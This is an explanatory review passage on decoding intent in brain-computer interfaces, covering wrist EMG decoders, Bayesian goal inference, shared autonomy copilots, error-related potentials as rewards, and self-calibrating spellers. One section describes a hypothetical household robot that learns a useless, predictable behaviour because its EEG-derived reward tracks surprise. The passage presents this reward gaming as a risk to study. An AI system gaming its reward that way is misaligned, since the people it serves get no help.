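Kaifosh and Reardon instead calibrated their decoder on people other than the user. Their wristband records muscle activity through 16 channels. Between 162 and 6,627 people, depending on the task, wore it while following prompts to turn the wrist, make small finger gestures or write with an imaginary pen. Participants took the band off between sessions and put it back in a slightly different place, so that the training data would include variation in its position.

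A decoder trained on one person works poorly on another. In a study that trained a separate gesture decoder for each of 100 people, 98 got better results from their own decoder than from anyone else's. The study also found no groups of people with similar signals, which ruled out using a small set of standard decoders. But a single large network trained on everyone improved steadily as the number of people grew, and its inner layers responded less and less to who was wearing the wristband and how it was positioned.

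People who had never used such a decoder then tried it with no calibration, and all of them completed every trial. In the gesture task they made 0.88 gestures a second, against 1.45 with a game controller. In the handwriting task they wrote 20.9 words a minute, compared with 25.1 for people writing on a surface without a pen and 36 on a phone keyboard. The users improved with practice, and a supervisor coached them during the first block and occasionally later, so the figures reflect some learning by the users as well as the decoder's ability to generalise.

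Personal data still helps even when a network has been trained on 6,400 people. Another 20 minutes of labelled handwriting from the user reduced the typical error by 16 per cent, and people with the worst initial results gained most. A network tuned to one person usually became worse for everyone else.

A generic decoder of this sort chooses among possible codes by assuming that a new user's code resembles those of the people in the training set. If thousands of people have used sound A for yes, the next person probably does too. This assumption is plausible for wrist EMG because healthy forearms contain the same muscles in much the same places. It is less plausible for someone whose muscles a surgeon rearranged during an amputation, or who can no longer move their hand as they intend. The training data came from people who could make the gestures on request.

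The assumption fails for implants because, as *From monkeys to humans* explains, no neuron in one brain corresponds to a particular neuron in another, so a decoder of firing rates cannot simply be moved between individuals. The paper instead reduces each animal's neural activity to a few underlying signals, then aligns those signals between animals. In one comparison of two monkeys, the signals for eight reaching targets followed roughly parallel paths even before alignment. But a person with a new implant still has to supply some labeled data or rely on methods that start without any.

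## Inferring a goal when the decoder is already calibrated

Once the code is known from calibration, only the goal has to be inferred. In the lamp example, a machine that starts with the rule that sound A means yes can identify what the person wants from a single sound. Real decoders make mistakes, so a machine has to combine many uncertain readings, which can come from commands or reactions. If the calibration is wrong, combining more readings makes the machine more confident in the wrong goal.

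### Adding up noisy commands

Suppose a robot arm stands in front of two cups and the person wants one of them. The decoder outputs "left" or "right" several times, and calibration has shown that each output points to the wanted cup with probability 0.7. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal:

P(goal | commands) ∝ P(goal) × P(commands | goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of that goal before any command arrives. The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

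Say the two cups are equally likely at first, and the decoder outputs "left" three times and "right" once. If the person wants the left cup, three outputs are correct and one is wrong, which has probability 0.7³ × 0.3 = 0.1029. If the person wants the right cup, the probability is 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.0189. The probability that the person wants the left cup is therefore 0.1029 / (0.1029 + 0.0189), or about 0.84.

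Each "left" multiplies the odds in favour of the left cup by 0.7/0.3, about 2.3, and each "right" divides them by the same amount. Only the difference between the number of "lefts" and "rights" matters, not their order. A machine that waits until it is 95 per cent sure needs a difference of four, which takes about nine commands on average.

If the code is inverted, so that each output points to the wrong cup with probability 0.7, the same four commands give the right-hand cup a probability of 0.84. A machine that assigns a 10 per cent probability to its decoder being inverted should give the left-hand cup a probability of 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16, or about 0.78. Further commands cannot raise this above 0.9, because with equal priors on the two cups they carry no information about whether the decoder is inverted.

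The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If a baseline shift biases every output to the left, four outputs may provide little more evidence about the goal than one.

### Goals that the decoder confuses

When there are more than two goals, a decoder can have high overall accuracy and still be unable to tell two of them apart. For example, a decoder choosing among ten objects might identify eight of them perfectly but output "object nine" whenever the person wants object nine or object ten. If all ten objects are equally likely, it is right 90 per cent of the time. But it can never distinguish object ten from object nine, however many times the person repeats the command.

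Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turn this into a theorem. They start from the decoder's confusion matrix *C*, a table with one row per goal that gives the probability of each output when the person has that goal. For any two goals *i* and *j*, they measure how different the rows are with a quantity called the Chernoff information. If the decoder produces an output at every step, this is

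Γ = −log min Σ *C*(*i*, *m*)^(1−*s*) × *C*(*j*, *m*)^*s*

where the sum runs over the possible outputs *m*, and the minimum is over all *s* between 0 and 1. For the two cups, the minimum is at *s* = ½, the sum is 2 × √0.21 ≈ 0.917, and Γ is about 0.087. The probability that the machine favours the wrong cup after *t* commands is at most e^(−*t*Γ), or 0.917^*t*. Adding up this bound over all *t* gives about 11, so the machine will on average spend at most 11 steps favouring the wrong cup, however long the session lasts. If two rows are identical, Γ is zero and no such limit exists. The time spent on the wrong goal then grows in proportion to the length of the session.

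Replacing 0.7 with 0.3 leaves Γ unchanged, so a decoder that is usually wrong is as informative as one that is usually right, provided the machine has the correct confusion matrix. The theorem assumes that matrix is known. In practice, it comes from calibration.

The researchers simulated five decoders that chose among four goals with the same 50 per cent accuracy, to show the effect of confusable goals. They measured *regret*, here the total extra distance from the target over 600 steps compared with a machine that knew the goal. Regret ranged from 22.7 to 162.6. They also replayed EEG from a person imagining four kinds of movement, using two decoders that had both scored 35.1 per cent on validation data. In a simulated reaching task, one decoder produced 9.6 times as much regret as the other. Accuracy may explain part of that difference, because the better decoder scored 48.3 per cent on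 the new data and the other 34.7. Across many pairs of equally accurate EEG decoders that used the same features of the signal, the researchers' measure for predicting which decoder would do worse was right only 56 per cent of the time. It was right 77 per cent of the time when the decoders used different kinds of sensor.

### Helping before the goal is certain

In *shared autonomy*, the person and the machine control a device together, and the machine uses its estimate of the person's goal to help. The simplest scheme waits until one goal is nearly certain and then steers towards it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) points out that under this scheme, the estimate may not be certain enough for the machine to help until the person has almost reached the goal, when little is left to help with.

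A machine can often help before it knows the goal. If both cups stand at the far side of the table, moving the arm forward brings it closer to either. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) formalises this by choosing the action with the lowest expected remaining cost, averaged over the possible goals. Computing that cost exactly is intractable, because the machine would have to plan for everything it might learn later. Hindsight optimisation simplifies the problem by assuming that the goal will become known after the next step. In the paper's user study, people finished tasks faster and with less input than under a scheme that first predicted the goal and then blended in its help. Participants' ratings were mixed, though, because some disliked giving up control.

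Commands from a joystick or a decoded cursor have a direction, so they can carry more information than "left" or "right". Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, use a common model of a person who is roughly but not perfectly rational:

P(command | position, goal) ∝ exp(−*β* × cost)

The cost is 0.7 times the command's deviation from the ideal direction plus 0.3 times its deviation from the ideal size. The parameter *β* expresses how closely people follow the ideal. Farhadi and colleagues set it to 10 after fitting the model to 1,968 cursor paths with known goals. Suppose someone's push is 10 degrees off the direction of one cup and 30 degrees off the direction of another, and its size suits both equally well. The difference of 20 degrees is 0.35 radians, so the push is about 12 times as likely if the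 person wants the first cup as if they want the second (exp(10 × 0.7 × 0.35) ≈ 12). With *β* at 1, as it might be for a much noisier signal, the factor would be about 1.3. A wrong *β* therefore makes the machine too confident or too hesitant.

The system then combines the person's command with one from a program that knows good paths:

action = (1 − *γ*) × person's command + *γ* × program's command

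A neural network chooses *γ* from the situation and the full set of goal probabilities. *γ* started at around 0.28 and rose to about 0.74 as the goal became clearer, and it was higher near obstacles. Twelve people tried this with a game controller. Their success rate rose from 72.1 per cent without help to 98.3 per cent with it, and their average time fell from 8.4 to 3.3 seconds. When people set the level of help themselves, they succeeded 86.8 per cent of the time. A game controller gives far cleaner commands than EEG. The screen also highlighted the inferred goal, so people could see when the system was wrong.

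### What a wrong inference costs

A machine that helps towards the wrong goal is worse than one that doesn't help, because the person has to notice the error and work against it. If helping towards the right cup saves 5 seconds and helping towards the wrong one wastes 20, then helping saves time on average only when the machine's best guess has a probability above 20/25, or 0.8. The four commands in the earlier example gave 0.84, which is enough. The machine that allowed for a 10 per cent chance of an inverted decoder reached only 0.78, so it should wait.

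Background knowledge can also mislead. If a camera shows that only the right cup is full, the machine might start with odds of nine to one in favour of that cup. Three commands to the left and one to the right shift the odds towards the left cup by a factor of 5.4, but the machine still gives the right cup a 62 per cent chance. A person who wants the empty cup, perhaps to wash it, has to keep sending commands to the left. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) describes this dilemma for a mobile robot. A sudden change in the user's command may be noise, which the controller should filter out, or a real intention, and filtering that out could take the user to the wrong place.

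People seem to care about this risk as well as about speed. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) warns that erratic or incorrect help makes users more frustrated. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that users have preferred more control even where a highly autonomous system outperformed direct control by brain signals. But controlling every movement through a BCI is tiring. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities*, a 2026 editorial, describes a system by Douglas and colleagues in which more autonomy greatly reduced users' workload without reducing their accuracy.

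### An AI copilot for EEG

In 2025, Lee and colleagues published a test of shared autonomy with EEG in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Three participants had no motor impairments and one was paralysed from the waist down. Each wore a cap of electrodes, and a decoder turned their EEG into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. A second program, the copilot, used a camera to infer what the person was trying to do. UCLA Samueli, the researchers' engineering school, stresses in *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) that the copilot did not track participants' eyes.

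The first task was to move the cursor to eight targets and hold it on each for at least half a second. The second was to use the arm to move four blocks on a table to marked positions. All four people finished both tasks significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed participant moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not complete that task without it. His cursor control was almost four times better with the copilot, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025).

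Eduardo Fernández, a biomedical engineer who commented on the study, called it a preliminary proof of concept. It had one patient and no control group, and the tasks did not imitate daily life. With four blocks on a table, a copilot has few goals to choose from, and if it heads for the wrong block, the person loses some time. In a kitchen there are many more possible goals, and some mistakes, such as picking up a pan of boiling water, are much more serious. Completion times also combine the time the copilot saves when it is right with the time people spend correcting it, so a large average gain doesn't show how often it was wrong.

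Finishing the task also does not show how much of the information came from the brain. A copilot that detects four blocks and their positions already has most of what it needs, and the EEG may only have to indicate which block comes next. That may be fine for someone who wants the blocks moved, but it makes success with a copilot weak evidence that the decoder is good, or even calibrated correctly.

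### Detecting an error potential in a single trial

A machine can also infer the goal from a person's reactions to its actions, most often from the error-related potential. This response is strongest over the front and middle of the scalp, and researchers believe it arises largely in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, distinguish seven types of error potential, according to who made the error and how the person learned of it. The two that matter most here follow an *interaction error*, in which a person gives a command and the machine does something else, and an *observation error*, in which a person watches a machine they don't control make a mistake. The reviewers tried to work out which peaks to expect for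 each type, but timings differed from study to study even when the tasks were similar. A detector therefore has to learn from labelled examples instead of looking for one standard shape, though a later section describes methods that read error potentials without labels.

Kim, Shin and Lee used a typical method in the robot study discussed below. They started with recordings from 32 electrodes, kept only frequencies between 1 and 20 hertz, and extracted the two seconds around each event. At 256 samples a second, each event becomes a 32 × 512 grid of numbers, labeled by whether the robot had made an error. A small neural network, EEGNet, learned which rhythms and combinations of electrodes separate the two classes. For a new event, it outputs a probability *p* that the person perceived an error.

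*Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reports that such detectors keep working several months after calibration. This makes error potentials more stable than the implanted recordings in the previous section. People with ALS produce similar responses to healthy people, which is encouraging for assistive devices. But the response is smaller when people merely watch a machine than when they control it, and it weakens when they pay less attention. If a bored user's responses become too small to detect, the system will treat the machine's errors as actions the user approved of.

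The most direct use of an error potential is to undo the last action. Suppose a decoder gets 30 of every 100 cursor movements wrong, and the error detector is right the usual 80 per cent of the time. The machine undoes 24 of the 30 wrong movements, but also 14 of the 70 correct ones. Of the 62 movements that remain, 6 are wrong, or about 10 per cent. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe a live test with two people in which the error rate fell from about 30 to under 9 per cent, close to this estimate. If the detector's outputs were reversed, the machine would keep 24 wrong movements and 14 correct ones, so 63 per cent of the remaining movements would be wrong.

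### From a probability of error to a reward

Undoing an action fixes one mistake but leaves the policy unchanged. To learn from the response, a machine can convert the probability of error, *p*, into a reward, most simply *r* = 1 − *p*. The reward then falls from 1 towards 0 as the action becomes more likely to have looked wrong.

Single rewards of this kind are unreliable. If 20 of every 100 movements are wrong, an 80 per cent detector flags 16 of them, but also 16 of the 80 correct movements, so half of its alarms are false. Reinforcement learning can still work because it averages over many attempts. Suppose the detector gives a reward of 1 when it detects no error and 0 when it detects one, and is right with probability *a* for both correct and wrong movements. A correct movement then earns an average reward of *a*, and a wrong one 1 − *a*. The difference is 2*a* − 1, or 0.6 when *a*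 is 0.8. At 54 per cent, the lowest accuracy in the review by Achanccaray and colleagues, the difference is only 0.08, and telling a good action from a bad one takes almost 90 times as many attempts as at 80 per cent.

The robot usually receives some reward from the task as well:

total reward = task reward + *α* × reward from EEG

The weight *α* determines how much the decoded reaction counts. Adding a constant to the EEG reward can also change the robot's behavior. If an episode ends as soon as the robot succeeds, a reward that is always positive encourages it to delay, because each extra step adds reward. Subtracting *p* from 0.5 instead of from 1 mostly avoids this problem, since an uncertain reading, with *p* near 0.5, then adds almost no reward.

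### Two studies with a simulated robot arm

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tested the idea on a robot arm that had to pick up a red can and carry it past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. The arm and the objects existed only in a physics simulator. The EEG was real, but it came from a public dataset that Ehrlich and Cheng had recorded from 12 people years earlier, and the software replayed it during training. (*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, mentioned in the first section, is the same study in the form of a thesis.)

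In the original experiment, as Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe it, each of those 12 people pressed a key for left, right or up, and a robot turned its head either in that direction or in a different one. They had never seen the arm, so the training included neither live reactions to it nor their preferences about its movements.

The researchers compared three kinds of reward. The sparse reward came only from finishing the task, with penalties for collisions. The dense reward also scored how closely the arm followed an ideal path they had defined. The third replaced that extra score with decoded EEG. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of trials with EEG, compared with 54 per cent for the dense reward and none for the sparse one. The researchers call the EEG result comparable to the dense reward. Results varied so much between runs that the difference might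 not be reliable, but this variation also makes it hard to show that the two rewards work equally well.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings in a similar simulation, with 0.5 − *p* as the EEG reward and longer training. This time the sparse reward alone reached 22 per cent, and the study had no dense baseline:

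| Weight on the EEG reward | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (sparse reward only) | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

The two studies differ on how much weight the EEG should get. Kim, Shin and Lee got their best results with the highest weight they tried, 0.7, but in the later study a weight of 0.5 did worse than no EEG. Kim, Shin and Jang suggest that a high weight amplifies noise in the signal and makes the arm overcautious, which would explain why the arm had both the fewest collisions and the fewest successes at 0.5.

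A bigger problem is that neither paper explains how the software chose which recorded response to play after each arm movement. If it played an "error" recording whenever the arm did something bad, a rule in the software had already judged the movement, and the EEG only added realistic noise to that judgement. If it played recordings regardless of what the arm did, the reward contained no information about the arm, and any improvement must have come from something else. Neither study included a comparison with shuffled recordings, which would have helped to tell these cases apart. At most, the results show that a learner can tolerate a reward as noisy as a real EEG decoder's. The older experiment by Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, with seven people and hand gestures, is stronger evidence that live reactions can teach a robot, although its task was much simpler.

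### Reading performance from blood oxygen

Error potentials mark single events. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* looks for a more graded signal in fNIRS recordings from the front of the brain. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues at Tufts University asked 25 people to perform three simulated tasks or watch a program perform them. The tasks were moving an object with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft and steering a bird between obstacles. When people watched, the program performed well at first but could switch to poor moves, with a probability of about 0.3.

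The researchers labelled each moment by comparing the chosen action with the choices of ten near-optimal programs, so that an unusual but good move would not count as a mistake. They trained ordinary classifiers to predict the labels from the recordings. A neural network scored 76.7 per cent at separating good play from poor play, and 72.2 per cent when it also had to identify the worst play. Both results were better than chance, but most classifiers did poorly on new people or new tasks.

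No program learned from this signal, and the slow blood response would make that difficult, since a robot that acts once a second would make several more moves before the reaction to the first one appeared. The labels also don't show what the classifiers detected. A spacecraft that is about to crash looks different from one that is landing smoothly, and it may make a viewer tense or more attentive. A classifier could predict performance correctly from any of these differences, whether or not the person disapproved.

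### Disapproval or surprise

The same doubt applies to error potentials. Using them as a reward assumes that the response means "I didn't want that". It might instead mean "I didn't expect that", and *A deep neural network and transfer learning combined method for cross-task classification* defines error potentials as responses to perceived wrongdoing or unexpected events. The two readings make different predictions for only two kinds of movement:

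| Robot's movement | Response if it tracks disapproval | Response if it tracks surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted and expected | Weak | Weak |
| Wanted but unexpected | Weak | Strong |
| Unwanted but expected | Strong | Weak |
| Unwanted and unexpected | Strong | Strong |

Calibration recordings mostly contain movements from the first and last rows. In the training recordings of Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, for example, only 11 per cent of the robot's movements were wrong, so errors were rare enough to be surprising. A detector can score well on such data whether it responds to error or to surprise.

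The distinction between disapproval and surprise matters once a robot starts to optimise the reward. Imagine a household robot that drives back to its charger every time its owner asks for a drink. After a week the owner fully expects this but still disapproves. Suppose the detector flags 80 per cent of movements that evoke a strong response and 20 per cent of the others. With *r* = 1 − *p* (again taking *p* as 0 or 1), the robot's average reward is 0.2 if the response tracks disapproval and 0.8 if it tracks surprise. A useful robot that brings the right drink 90 per cent of the time and makes unpredictable mistakes averages 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the useless robot scores higher if the response tracks surprise. A robot can learn the useless behaviour without intending to exploit the reward, because trial and error favours whatever scores best (a later section covers learners that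 influence their feedback on purpose).

Several findings support the surprise reading. In *Learning From the Slips of Others*, people watched algorithms make mistakes, and part of their brain response was larger when a reliable algorithm erred than when an unreliable one did, as one would expect if rare errors are more surprising. *Slip or fallacy?*, a study of pianists, cites work from the same laboratory suggesting that expectation can completely explain an apparent effect of good and bad outcomes when people watch others act. *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions* summarises an experiment by Ferdinand and colleagues in which unexpected good news and unexpected bad news produced early responses of about the same size, although a later part of the response was larger for good news.

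The best evidence that people's response to errors is more than surprise comes from experiments with frequent errors. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe two in which the machine was wrong 40 and 50 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, correct movements are as frequent as errors, so frequency alone would make them equally surprising. People still responded differently to errors and correct movements, though the difference was smaller than when errors were rare. Pezzetta and colleagues showed people everyday actions in virtual reality that went wrong more often than right, and errors still produced the larger response.

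These results rule out the idea that error potentials respond only to how rare an event is, but they could still be a response to surprise. People may keep expecting a machine to obey them, or a hand to grasp a glass properly, even after many failures. *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions* offers this explanation for the virtual-reality result, and notes that people tend to be overoptimistic about outcomes. For a robot that learns from error potentials, this kind of surprise is almost as useful as disapproval, since it still separates wanted movements from unwanted ones. But it might fade if the robot fails in the same way every time. Random errors don't test this, even if they occur half the time, because people can't predict which movement will be wrong.

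The response probably reflects both disapproval and surprise, and the charger example shows how much disapproval is needed. If the detector flags more than 26 per cent of a robot's fully expected trips to the charger, only slightly above the 20 per cent false-alarm rate, that robot earns less than the useful robot's 0.74. But a robot that has just started learning, and brings the right drink only 60 per cent of the time, earns 0.56 at the same alarm rates. The detector then has to flag at least 44 per cent of the trips to the charger to keep the useless robot from scoring higher. The risk is therefore greatest early in training, when doing something useless but predictable can look better than trying to help.

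Calibration has to include the two middle rows of the table. More recordings of rare, unexpected errors won't show which reading a detector has learned, just as flipping the lamp's switch more times didn't reveal the code. To fill in those rows, an experimenter could have the robot repeat a known mistake until people expect it, and occasionally have it do what they want in a way they didn't foresee.

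## Finding the goal and the code together by testing for consistency

A machine that learns from error potentials usually needs 300 to 600 labelled examples before a person can use it. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues showed in *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (2014) that it can start with none if it has a list of possible goals. For each goal, their program labels the recorded signals "correct" or "wrong" according to how the person would have judged each past action if that were the goal. It then fits a decoder to each set of labels and keeps the goal whose labels separate the signals best. Wrong goals do worse because their labels group some of the person's "correct" signals with "wrong" ones.

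The method assumes that the person pursues one goal throughout and uses similar signals for the same judgement. The signals can be anything. In *An intriguing AI paradigm*, Grizou describes an earlier robot that arranged cubes while a person judged its moves aloud. The person could say "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect, and the method would work as well as with "yes" and "no". The program also doesn't need a list of possible codes. Each possible goal determines the labels for the signals, and those labels determine the decoder, so 25 goals require only 25 decoders.

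### A row of seven cells

Grizou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cursor that moves left or right along a row of seven cells. Suppose the person wants it to reach cell 7, at the right-hand end. After each move the machine records one number, which for this person is 2 or 3 after a move towards the target and 7 or 8 after a move away from it. The machine has no information about what the numbers mean. The cursor starts in cell 3 and makes eight moves, with these invented signals:

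| Move | Signal | Label if the target is cell 7 | Label if it is cell 4 | Label if it is cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 7 | wrong | wrong | correct |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | correct | correct | wrong |
| 3 to 4 | 3 | correct | correct | wrong |
| 4 to 5 | 3 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 5 to 6 | 2 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 6 to 5 | 8 | wrong | correct | correct |
| 5 to 4 | 7 | wrong | correct | correct |
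| 4 to 3 | 8 | wrong | wrong | correct |

If the target is cell 7, the "correct" group contains 2, 2, 3 and 3 and the "wrong" group contains 7, 7, 8 and 8, so any cut-off between 3 and 7 separates them. If the target is cell 4, both groups contain 2, 3, 7 and 8, and no decoder could tell them apart. The evidence against cell 4 comes from combining moves on both sides of it. On the left, a move towards cell 4 is also a move towards cell 7, so the labels are the same for either target. On the right, the labels are opposite.

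Cell 1 separates the signals exactly as well as cell 7, but with the labels swapped. This is the same ambiguity as with the lamp, so more moves left and right won't resolve it.

Grizou and colleagues suggest adding a "stop" action that is valid only at the target. If the cursor stops in cell 4, the person should object whether the target is cell 1 or cell 7. But the two readings predict different signals for that objection, 7 or 8 if the target is cell 7 and 2 or 3 if it is cell 1. A signal of 8 would therefore indicate cell 7. Stopping in cell 7 wouldn't distinguish the readings, because the stop is correct if the target is cell 7 and wrong if it is cell 1, and both readings then predict a 2 or a 3. The cursor has to stop between the two ends, where stopping is wrong under both goals, just as moving down the stem of the T-shaped corridor was.

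### From overlap to a decision

EEG provides many numbers per action. The 2014 program used 34, from two electrodes, covering the period from 200 to 700 milliseconds after the action. For each goal, it describes the "correct" signals and the "wrong" signals by two Gaussian distributions and measures how much these overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient *ρ*. The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they move apart. When each signal is a single number,

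*ρ* = e^(−*D*), with *D* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)² / (4(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)) + ½ ln((*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²) / (2*σ*₁*σ*₂))

where *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the means of the two groups and *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ their standard deviations. For cell 7, the means are 2.5 and 7.5 and both variances are 0.25, so *D* is 12.5 and *ρ* is about 0.000004. For cell 4 the groups are identical, so *D* is 0 and *ρ* is 1. A goal's score is 1 − *ρ*.

Some people's signals separate much less cleanly than others', so no single cutoff score can identify the right goal for everyone. The program therefore compares the goals with one another. After every action, it multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's latest score, then scales the weights to add up to 1. It accepts a goal once that goal's weight reaches 0.99.

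The eight moves in the table can't distinguish cell 6 from cell 7 as the target, because only a move between those two cells would be judged differently depending on which one it was. Suppose the cursor returns to cell 6 in moves that produce signals of 2, 3 and 2, then moves to cell 7 and produces another 2. If the target were cell 6, that last move would be wrong, so its signal of 2 would be grouped with the 7s and 8s. The score of cell 6 falls to 0.69, while that of cell 7 stays close to 1. If the scores stayed at those values, cell 7 would hold more than 99 per cent of the two cells' combined weight after 13 updates.

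Yet only one signal distinguishes the two cells. Each score uses the whole record, so the program would in effect count that signal 13 times. If that signal was a fluke, the program would assign high confidence to the wrong cell.

Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, report that overconfident estimates did cause failures, and they replaced the overlap score. For each signal, their program fits the two distributions to all the other signals, then calculates how probable the omitted signal is, given the label that the goal implies. It multiplies these probabilities, so each signal serves as a test only once. The new distributions also have heavier tails, so a single odd reaction has less effect.

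### Choosing actions that tell the goals apart

The program also has to decide where to move the cursor next. It learns very little by moving the cursor toward the most likely goal. If the cursor only moves right along the row, the signals the program collects all mean "correct" if the goal is cell 7 and all mean "wrong" if the goal is cell 1, so either way it has no second group to compare them with.

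A good test is an action for which the readings predict different signals, whether or not they predict different judgements. At cell 4, moving right is correct if the target is cell 7 and wrong if it is cell 1, but both readings predict a signal of 2 or 3, so the signal wouldn't distinguish them. Stopping at cell 4 is a better test, even though it is wrong under both goals, because the readings predict different signals for it.

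The 2014 program measures this for every action *a* in every position *s*:

*U*(*s*, *a*) = −Σ *S*ᵢⱼ(*s*, *a*) × *p*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ

The sum runs over all pairs of goals *i* and *j*, with weights *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ. *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between the signals expected under the two goals, so *U* is high when likely goals would produce different signals. The program plans routes towards positions where *U* is high, and heads for a goal only after accepting it.

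Grizou and colleagues compared this planner with others in simulations that used recorded EEG from ten people. A planner that headed straight for the most likely goal never identified the target within the limit of 400 actions, and one based only on uncertainty about the goal also did poorly. The planner based on predicted signals was the fastest.

### Tests with live brain signals

Four people then used the system on a grid of 25 squares. The cursor could move in four directions or signal that it had reached the target, which is equivalent to the "stop" action. In each run, the researchers gave the person a target and asked them to mentally judge each of the cursor's actions, which came every three seconds. Each person did five runs of 200 actions.

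The program identified the target in all 20 runs, after an average of 85 actions (range 47 to 157). At three seconds each, 85 actions take a little over four minutes, whereas collecting 300 to 600 calibration examples at the same pace would take 15 to 30 minutes. Once the program has found a target, it can label all the signals that led there and use them as calibration data for the next target.

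The 2015 follow-up tested eight people for 500 actions each, about 50 minutes including rests, and gave them a new target whenever the cursor reached one. The first target took 165 actions on average and later ones about 60. Iturrate and colleagues also simulated ordinary calibration on the same recordings:

| Average per person | Self-calibration | Simulated ordinary calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Actions until the first target | 165 | 306, of which 202 for calibration |
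| Correct targets | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| Wrong targets | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Most of the gain in correct targets comes from skipping the 202 calibration actions. In the roughly 298 actions left after calibration, the calibrated system reached one correct target about every 75 actions, compared with every 73 for the self-calibrating system. The self-calibrating system chose the wrong target about 18 per cent of the time, and results varied a lot between people. One person reached 16 correct targets and 2 wrong ones, while another reached 2 of each.

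Choosing a wrong target does some lasting damage, because the program labels the signals according to that target and learns from those labels. The damage is limited because the same moves are often correct for two different targets. For all eight people, more than 90 per cent of the final labels were right. Iturrate and colleagues suggest starting with a few minutes of ordinary calibration for people whose decoders were harmed by the wrong labels.

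The program also has a second way to break ties between two opposite labellings. Error responses have more power on average than responses to correct actions, so the program favours the labelling whose "wrong" signals are stronger. Like the assumption that people seldom say A for no, this is background knowledge about the code. If someone's responses had the opposite pattern, this rule would push the program towards the wrong goal.

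The person also must not change their mind on the way to a target. If someone aims for cell 7 and then switches to cell 1, no single goal gives consistent labels for the whole record. According to Iturrate and colleagues, such a switch could greatly delay a decision and spoil many of the labels the program learns from afterwards.

### Spellers that know how often the target appears

In a common type of EEG speller, groups of letters flash on a screen while the person attends to one letter. Flashes that include this letter evoke a different response from the rest. The designer controls the flashes, so the program can calculate how many include the target letter without first identifying that letter.

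Hübner, Verhoeven and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from label proportions in brain-computer interfaces*, used two kinds of flashing sequence. In one kind, every letter appears in 3 of 8 flashes, and in the other, every letter appears in 2 of 18. If *T* is the average response to a flash with the target and *N* the average response to one without it, then

average of the 8-flash sequences = 3/8 × *T* + 5/8 × *N*

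average of the 18-flash sequences = 2/18 × *T* + 16/18 × *N*

If the two averages are 37 and 18, the only solution is *T* = 82 and *N* = 10. Swapping *T* and *N* would change the first average from 37 to 55, so the known proportions rule out the opposite reading, which the row of cells left possible.

Solving the equations also magnifies noise, since an error of 1 in the first average becomes an error of 3.37 in *T*. The equations hold only if a target flash produces the same response in both kinds of sequence. To make this more likely, Hübner and colleagues interleaved the sequences and added dummy symbols so that every flash lit 12 symbols. Thirteen people spelled 84.5 per cent of characters correctly with no calibration, and 90.2 per cent after roughly the first seven characters. Each character took about 25 seconds.

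*A Bayesian Model for Exploiting Application Constraints to Enable Unsupervised Training* (Kindermans, Verstraeten and Schrauwen, 2012) introduced an earlier approach. It starts with a random decoder, then alternates between using the decoder to estimate the labels and refitting it to those estimates. When Hübner and colleagues ran it on their own recordings, it either worked very well early on or made little progress for a long time, depending on the initial decoder. By the end of a 63-character sentence, it usually beat the method based on proportions.

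*UMM* (Sosulski and Tangermann, 2023) applies the consistency test to spellers. The program treats each letter in turn as the target, averages the brain responses to flashes that include it and, separately, to those that don't, and picks the letter with the largest difference between the two averages. In replays of recordings from healthy people, it identified 99.92 per cent of letters in one dataset and 99.47 per cent in another.

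On recordings from eight people with ALS, it identified 77.86 per cent of letters, while the original study achieved 97.5 per cent with calibration. For three of the eight, it got every letter wrong. Sosulski and Tangermann trace this to the speller's layout, which flashes letters a whole row or column at a time, and to early mistakes that the program then trained on.

Each letter in that speller appears in 20 of 120 flashes. When the program tests a letter in a different row and column from the target, its "target" group contains no target responses, and the other group of 100 contains all 20. The difference between the averages then has the wrong sign and is a fifth of its true size. It is normally smaller than the correct letter's difference, but noise can make it larger, and the program ignores the sign. If the program picks the wrong letter, it stores the reversed averages and uses them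 to read the next letter. A version that used only the current letter's responses did not collapse in this way, but it lost the benefit of earlier data.

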